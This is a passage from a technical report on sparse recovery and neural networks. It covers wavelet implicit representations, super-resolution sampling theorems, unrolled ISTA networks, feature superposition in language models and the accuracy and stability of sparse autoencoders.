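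On a photograph of 256 × 256 (65,536) pixels, the wavelet network, with about 181,000 weights, reached a high PSNR as fast as the specialised designs. In the CT test, the networks had to reconstruct a chest X-ray from 100 equally spaced measurements, using a loss that compared Radon transforms. In the super-resolution test, they had to produce an image with four times the resolution of the data. The wavelet network matched the other designs or did slightly better in both tests.

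### Choosing the scale with the path norm

Networks of this kind usually have a scale setting c, which turns each neuron into v·ψ(c·(w·x − b)). For a ReLU, c only multiplies the output, but for a wavelet, a large c makes the neuron narrower and steeper. Training could compensate for c by rescaling w and b, but gradient descent from small weights tends to keep the weights small. With weight decay, raising c is equivalent to dividing the penalty on the squared input weights by c².

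A wavelet neuron consists of ReLUs, and the absolute values of their seven coefficients add up to 16, so its path norm is 16·c·|v|·‖w‖. In a one-input example, Shenouda and colleagues found a norm of 131 at c = 0.5, 18 at c = 2 and 103 at c = 6. At c = 0.5 the wavelets were too wide and needed very large output weights, and at c = 6 the fit oscillated between the data points. The fit at c = 2, which had the smallest norm, was closest to the true function.

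The same held for two CT images and one super-resolution image. The networks for each CT image reached the same training loss, but the one with the lowest norm, summed over the layers, gave the best picture. One could therefore choose c by comparing norms, without held-out data. However, the tests covered only a few values of c on a few images. The norm formula also counts knots outside the data, so the stretched wavelet that equals a ReLU between −1 and 1 has a norm of 96, while the ReLU itself has a norm of 1.

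### Which property ReLUs lack

Since then, the survey *Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) has described a general shift towards localised atoms that adapt to the image. *FLAIR* (2025) argues that wavelet activations such as WIRE's give no explicit control over which frequencies the network learns. Hekal, Kim and Rocha Neto (2026), in *A Piecewise-Linear Activation Function for Implicit Neural Representations*, tried to isolate the missing property by changing the ReLU one step at a time while keeping it piecewise linear. They fitted 24 photographs with networks of five hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The last column of their results estimates how many of the 256 possible directions a layer's outputs use.

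| Activation function | PSNR (dB) | Directions used |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 24.0 | 39 |
| ReLU with a ceiling | 24.0 | 41 |
| One triangular bump, starting at zero | 27.3 | 79 |
| One up-and-down cycle, centred on zero | 31.0 | 184 |
| Four cycles in the same space | 37.3 | 238 |
| Eight cycles | 15.2 | 247 |
| WIRE (Gabor wavelet) | 35.8 | 227 |
| SIREN (sine) | 38.6 | 241 |

A PSNR of 24 corresponds to a typical error of about 6% of the brightness range, and a PSNR of 37.3 to about 1.4%. The version with four cycles is a sum of ten ReLUs, which supports the claim that ReLUs are sufficient. About half of the gain comes from localisation and the rest from oscillation. The B-spline wavelet has both properties, but Hekal and colleagues did not test it.

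Independent atoms are not enough for successful training, because in the row with eight cycles the layers used nearly every available direction and the network still failed to fit the images.

### Recovering an image from its low frequencies

An MRI scanner measures Fourier coefficients, the strengths of the waves that add up to the image. If it records only the low frequencies, many images fit the data, and setting the missing coefficients to zero produces ripples along edges in the image. In *Sampling Theory for Super-Resolution with Implicit Neural Representations*, Najaf and Ongie (2025) asked when the network of least norm that matches the measurements reproduces the true image exactly.

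The network converts the coordinates into Fourier features with whole-number frequencies up to K0 in each direction, then passes them to one layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a·max(0, τ(x)), where τ is a weighted sum of the features. Its output is nonzero only in the patches where τ is positive, with a crease around each patch. The creases contain arbitrarily high frequencies, which the scanner does not record.

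The theorems use a modified weight decay that penalises the size of each neuron's contribution to the image instead of the length of its input weights. By the usual balancing argument, this amounts to penalising a weighted ℓ1 norm of the output weights.

If the true image comes from a single neuron, it is the unique solution once the measurements include all frequencies up to 3·K0 in each direction, however wide the trained network is. This result already appeared in *Towards a Sampling Theory for Implicit Neural Representations* (Najaf and Ongie, 2024). For K0 = 10, this condition requires 3,721 coefficients to determine a neuron with 441 input weights.

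The later paper adds a theorem for s neurons with positive output weights and only four features, the sine and cosine of one full wave in each direction. For almost all input weights, the frequencies (k1, k2) with |k1| + |k2| ≤ 2s are enough. Five neurons therefore require 221 coefficients for 20 unknowns. The number of coefficients grows like s², faster than the number of random measurements in compressed sensing.

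In this theorem the penalty on a neuron is the integral of its output over the image, times |a|, where a is its output weight. If all output weights are positive, the total penalty is the integral of the image, which is the measured coefficient at frequency zero. A negative output weight on any active neuron makes the total larger. The penalty's only effect is therefore to enforce positive weights, and the theorem shows that no other positive combination matches the data.

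Najaf and Ongie trained networks of 100 neurons to recover random images generated by small networks. With the four features, the required cut-off frequency grew in proportion to the number of planted neurons. With 25 features, recovery generally failed with more than five planted neurons, either because training did not reach the global minimiser or because the solution was not unique. Ordinary weight decay did at least as well as the modified version, although the theorems do not cover it.

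The modified version was more accurate on more realistic test images. For an image made of small discs, its error was about a tenth of the error with ordinary weight decay. Accuracy improved only slightly on two brain images and a standard head image. Those three contain jumps in brightness, which no continuous network can reproduce exactly. Networks with up to 20 layers had lower errors and fewer ripples on the images with constant patches, but no theorem yet covers these networks.

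### Isolated spikes from the same kind of data

An older result in compressed sensing, from *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Super-Resolution* (Candès and Fernandez-Granda, 2012), covers this type of measurement. The signal is made of spikes at unknown positions between 0 and 1, and its Fourier coefficients are known up to a frequency fc. Minimising the sum of the absolute heights of the spikes, the continuous version of the ℓ1 norm, recovers the positions and heights exactly if fc is at least 128 and neighbouring spikes are at least 2/fc apart. With fc = 128, there are 257 coefficients and the spikes must be at least 1/64 apart. *Super-Resolution of Point Sources via Convex Programming* (2015) lowered the required distance to 1.26/fc, and numerical experiments suggest that the method can fail below 1/fc.

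The distance is necessary because these measurements are far from random. A low-frequency wave has nearly the same value at two neighbouring positions, so the matrix has nearly equal columns, like the matrix of activation patterns for a ReLU network. On a grid four times finer than the resolution of the data, there is a signal with 48 neighbouring nonzero entries that the measurement shrinks by a factor of more than 10^67, so any noise would hide it.

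The result carries over to linear splines, because the second derivative of a linear spline consists of spikes. Candès and Fernandez-Granda showed that a periodic linear spline is the unique minimiser of the one-input weight-decay penalty ∫|f″| if its knots are at least 2/fc apart. With point samples, by contrast, a knot can often move between data points without increasing the penalty.

In 2024, Najaf and Ongie similarly conjectured that frequencies up to 3·s·K0 suffice for s neurons if the directions of the input weights are well separated. Their theorem for positive output weights does not require this separation, and neither does the corresponding result for spikes. *Exact Reconstruction using Beurling Minimal Extrapolation* (2011) proved that 2s + 1 measurements of a suitable kind determine s positive spikes, however close together they are. With noise, however, the error bounds for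 positive spikes grow without limit as the spikes approach each other, according to *The Sliding Frank-Wolfe Algorithm and its Application to Super-Resolution Microscopy* (2018). Najaf and Ongie's theorems assume exact measurements, so they do not show how well the network recovers two nearly identical neurons from a noisy scan.

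## Networks that perform sparse recovery: unrolled algorithms and sparse autoencoders

So far, this report has used sparse recovery to describe which weights training selects. A network can also perform the recovery itself, taking a measurement vector y = Ax as input and returning an estimate of the sparse vector x. The simplest way to build such a network is to have each layer compute one iteration of a recovery algorithm. Researchers who study language models use a one-iteration version to look for sparse structure inside the model.

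### One iteration is one layer

The iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) minimises ‖Ax − y‖² + λ‖x‖₁, where ‖x‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm. It works like iterative hard thresholding, but soft-thresholds every entry after the gradient step:

x ← S(x − Aᵀ(Ax − y)), with threshold t = λ/2.

Chou and colleagues note that the iterations converge to a minimiser if the largest singular value of A is below √2, which we can always arrange by rescaling the problem.

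The same step can be written as S(Wx + Aᵀy) with W = I − AᵀA. It multiplies by matrices and then applies a fixed function to every entry, as a network layer does. The function is a difference of two ReLUs:

S(c) = max(0, c − t) − max(0, −c − t).

A layer with two ReLU neurons per entry of x therefore performs one iteration exactly, provided that every layer also receives y.

Halving the earlier equation x1 + 2·x2 = 2 to x1/2 + x2 = 1 reduces its singular value to about 1.12. With λ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.1. Starting from (0, 0), the first layer computes Aᵀy = (0.5, 1) and shrinks it to (0.4, 0.9). This estimate gives a measurement of 1.1 instead of 1, so the gradient step in the second layer moves it to (0.35, 0.8), and thresholding gives (0.25, 0.7). The first entry reaches zero at the ninth layer, and the tenth returns (0, 0.9), the exact minimiser. It differs from the least ℓ1 solution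 (0, 1) because of the penalty.

### Training the layers

ISTA often converges slowly. In 2010 Gregor and LeCun proposed fixing the number of layers, replacing W and Aᵀ with trainable matrices that all layers share, and training the matrices and thresholds on pairs of signals and measurements. Their method, learned ISTA (LISTA), began a line of work on "unrolled" algorithms.

The speedup comes from needing fewer layers than ISTA needs iterations. ISTA uses one step size that is safe for the worst case, whereas a trained network can use a different step size and threshold in every layer. *Unrolled RF Holographic Imaging* (2026), which applies this to radio-wave imaging, trains only the step size and threshold of each layer and keeps A fixed, so each layer takes as much computation as one ISTA iteration.

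In the example, a single layer with step size 2 and threshold 1 turns (0, 0) into S(1, 2) = (0, 1), which is the sparse solution, but these values suit only signals of this size. If the true signal is (0, 1.2), the same layer returns (0.2, 1.4). *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) reviews research that derives the conditions a LISTA network's weights must meet to work for all sparse vectors, not just those like its training signals.

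Chou and colleagues bound how much worse an unrolled network can do on new signals than on its n training signals. The bound covers networks that keep A fixed and train only an orthonormal basis in which the signals are sparse. With m measurements, d unknowns and L layers, its main term is of order √(m·d·log(L)/n). For 100 measurements and 1,000 unknowns, n must be well above 100,000 before this term becomes small. Increasing the depth from 10 to 100 layers raises the term by only 41%, because all layers share the same basis and extra layers add no weights. The bound does not guarantee a small training error, but Chou and colleagues report that trained networks often outperform untrained algorithms in applications.

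### More features than dimensions

Inside a language model, each layer represents a piece of text as a list of m numbers, called its activations. Researchers often assume that these activations are a sum of directions, one for each feature of the text, such as being in French or mentioning a dog, with each direction multiplied by the strength of its feature. The activations are then h = Wx, where x lists the strengths of all d features and the columns of W are their directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions (d > m) if only a few are active at a time. Recovering x from h is then a compressed sensing problem, with the activations as measurements.

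Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the activation is h = x1 − x2. The readouts max(0, h) and max(0, −h) recover the two features correctly unless both are active. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, both are active on one input in 10,000, and the readouts explain 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains 50%, however rare the features are.

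The compressed sensing argument for larger layers goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022). The paper uses the bound that recovering s active features out of d requires a number of dimensions m of order s·log(d/s). A network layer is less powerful than a general recovery algorithm, so the paper treats this bound as an upper limit on superposition. For a fixed s, the bound allows d to grow exponentially with m. But if each feature is active a fixed fraction of the time, s grows with d, so d can grow only in proportion to m. Ignoring constants, the limit is about 22 features per dimension if each feature is active 1% of the time, and about 145 if each is active 0.1% of the time.

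The next layer of a language model takes weighted sums of the activations and applies a simple function to them, so it cannot run basis pursuit. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that one fixed linear readout can approximately recover every s-sparse x when m is of order s²·log d, and that m must be at least of order (s²/log s)·log(d/s). Adding a bias and an activation function to the readout does not significantly reduce the required m.

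Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, illustrate the gap between nonlinear and linear recovery with d = 1,000,000 features, of which s = 100 are active. The formulas give about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery, while a typical language model layer has 4,096. The figure of 20,000 is an extrapolation, because the lower bound of Garg and colleagues applies only if the allowed error exceeds √5·s^(3/2)/√d. That threshold is 2.2 here, although the features are at most 1 in absolute value. For an allowed error of 0.1, the theorem would apply only with more than 500 million features.

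A language model may also not need a guarantee that covers every possible combination of features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) asks only whether the single step max(0, WᵀWx + b) identifies the active features when each feature is 0 or 1. In m dimensions, well-spread directions overlap by about 1/√m. In the worst case, the overlaps of s active features all have the same sign and add up to s/√m, so recovery is certain only for s up to order √m. For a random combination, the signs mostly cancel and the sum is about √(s/m), so the step succeeds with high probability for s up to order m/log d, where d is the number of features. With 4,096 dimensions and a million features, these limits are 64 and about 300 active features, ignoring constants.

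### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who want to interpret a language model can record h but know neither x nor W. A sparse autoencoder estimates both. It is a network with one wide hidden layer that computes

a = max(0, E·h + b) and ĥ = D·a + c.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make ĥ close to h on many recorded activations, usually with an ℓ1 penalty on a. The popular TopK variant has no penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of a. The columns of D are the learned dictionary, and a is the estimate of x.

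A sparse autoencoder's encoder has the form of one ISTA step. For non-negative codes, the first iteration from zero is max(0, Dᵀh − t), and the autoencoder replaces Dᵀ with a separate trainable matrix E and −t with a trainable bias b. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes this as amortised sparse coding, in which the trained encoder produces a code in one pass instead of solving an optimisation problem for every input. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap.

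A ReLU encoder can miss a feature that full sparse recovery finds, even with only three features in two dimensions. If the feature directions are unit vectors 120° apart, any two have an inner product of −1/2. With true strengths (1, 0.4, 0), Dᵀh = (0.8, −0.1, −0.7), and an encoder with E = Dᵀ and b = 0 returns (0.8, 0, 0). It misses the second feature and underestimates the first. Full sparse recovery returns the true strengths. The three directions sum to zero, so the non-negative codes that produce the same h are (1 + c, 0.4 + c, c) with c ≥ 0, and the ℓ1 norm is smallest at c = 0.

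O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that no choice of E removes the gap. Suppose an encoder were correct for every single feature and every pair. To return feature 1 correctly at every strength, the first output must have zero bias and multiply feature 1's strength by 1. To stay correct when feature 2 is also active, it must not respond to feature 2. The same argument applies to every pair, so E·D would have to be the 3 × 3 identity matrix, which has rank 3. But E·D has rank at most 2, because h has only two entries.

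The argument applies whenever there are more features than dimensions and any two features can be active together. Under these conditions, no one-step encoder can recover every code perfectly, but one can still be right for most codes that occur. The argument does not apply to networks with several steps.

### The size of the gap

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured the gap on synthetic data with a known answer. They generated a million 768-dimensional vectors, each combining about 60 random atoms, and trained sparse autoencoders with as many atoms as the true dictionary. They then kept the learned dictionary and replaced the encoder with FISTA, an accelerated version of ISTA that runs separately on every input. The table shows their results for a ReLU autoencoder when all atoms are equally common. Perfect recovery would give a value of 1 for every figure.

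| True atoms | Similarity of learned to true atoms | Correlation with true coefficients, encoder | Correlation with true coefficients, FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |

Full sparse recovery removes most of the encoder's error when the dictionary is good, but hardly helps when it is bad. There are enough measurements, since 60·ln(12,288/60) is about 320, well below 768. TopK autoencoders followed the same pattern, and their dictionaries were already poor at 9,216 atoms.

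Barin-Pacela and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by testing combinations of features that did not occur together in training. FISTA with the true dictionary recovered the features almost perfectly at every size they tried. FISTA with a sparse autoencoder's dictionary did not match this, because many learned atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between FISTA and updates of the dictionary, found better atoms in small problems but failed when the number of features was large.

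Choi and colleagues made the alternating approach work at larger sizes with two changes. After FISTA has chosen the active atoms, they refit the coefficients without the penalty, which would turn (0, 0.9) into (0, 1) in the example above. They also penalise pairs of atoms that are active together and point in nearly the same direction. The method recovered the dictionary and coefficients almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, including those with 12,288 atoms and very unequal frequencies. The dictionary improved along with the coefficients, so the encoder's errors probably also damage the dictionary during training.

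The main advantage of the one-step encoder is speed. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares it with orthogonal matching pursuit, a recovery algorithm that selects atoms one by one and refits the coefficients. For an ordinary dense dictionary, the encoder was about 11,000 times faster. In a design with very sparse atoms, the two methods chose about 82% of the same atoms, and refitting lowered the relative error by 0.024.

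### Whether two runs find the same dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 atoms on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, starting from different random weights. Different runs shared only 30% of their features. If training recovered the true features, the runs would have learned the same atoms, up to their order. ReLU autoencoders with an ℓ1 penalty agreed more across runs than TopK autoencoders did.

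Some of the disagreement between training runs comes from how autoencoders are parametrised. As with any ReLU neuron, we can scale up an atom's encoder and scale down its decoder by the same factor without changing the output. *Aligned Training* (2026) identifies this freedom and the independence of the encoder and decoder as two sources of instability. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, separate runs agreed more when training aligned the encoder with the decoder.

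The one-step encoder also contributes. In the synthetic tests of Choi and colleagues, methods whose runs agreed more also came closer to the truth, with a correlation of 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for coefficients. On activations from two vision and two language models, their method improved agreement between runs by 17.6% for dictionaries and 35.9% for coefficients, compared with the average of six kinds of sparse autoencoder. Agreement on these activations is weaker evidence of accurate recovery than in the synthetic tests, because two runs can agree on atoms that are not the model's features.

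Better optimisation may not remove all the disagreement between training runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations. The others matter little individually, but together they span low-dimensional subspaces that do recur. For example, if activations fill a plane evenly, any two perpendicular atoms in that plane describe them equally well, so each run can learn a different pair.

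### Where the assumptions fail for language models

Recovery guarantees such as the one for basis pursuit assume a known dictionary. For a language model, nobody knows the features or how many there are. Theorems show that the dictionary is identifiable if the data are sparse and varied enough, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that this helps only if training finds the dictionary.

The atoms must also overlap little, as random directions do. Choi and colleagues used random atoms, with a typical overlap of about 0.04, and features that were active independently of one another. Features of language are often correlated, and Shi and colleagues describe small trained models in which correlated features form clusters of similar directions. Such models may still use these features, because Garg and colleagues show that a readout only needs to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of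 the other features. But nearly equal atoms violate restricted isometry, as similar activation patterns did. Recovery can fail even when the directions are well spread. If all three features in the plane are equally active, their directions cancel and h is zero, just as when none are active, so no decoder can recover them.

The activations are also not exactly sparse. O'Neill and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16,896 atoms on a 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2. It used about 36 atoms per input and left about 6% of the signal unexplained. Some of the remainder may not be a sparse combination of single directions. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that some quantities in language models vary along curves and that some concepts occupy several dimensions. A dictionary can only approximate a curve, and it needs many atoms to do so. The data may not determine where along the curve those atoms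 lie.

When the true features are unknown, researchers have to test recovery indirectly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did so by using the recovered codes to classify text. Codes optimised separately for each input, with a learned dictionary, gave better results than the raw activations on the small model Pythia-70M, and better results than TopK autoencoders on all eight data sets for Gemma 2 2B. But indirect tests can mislead. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.
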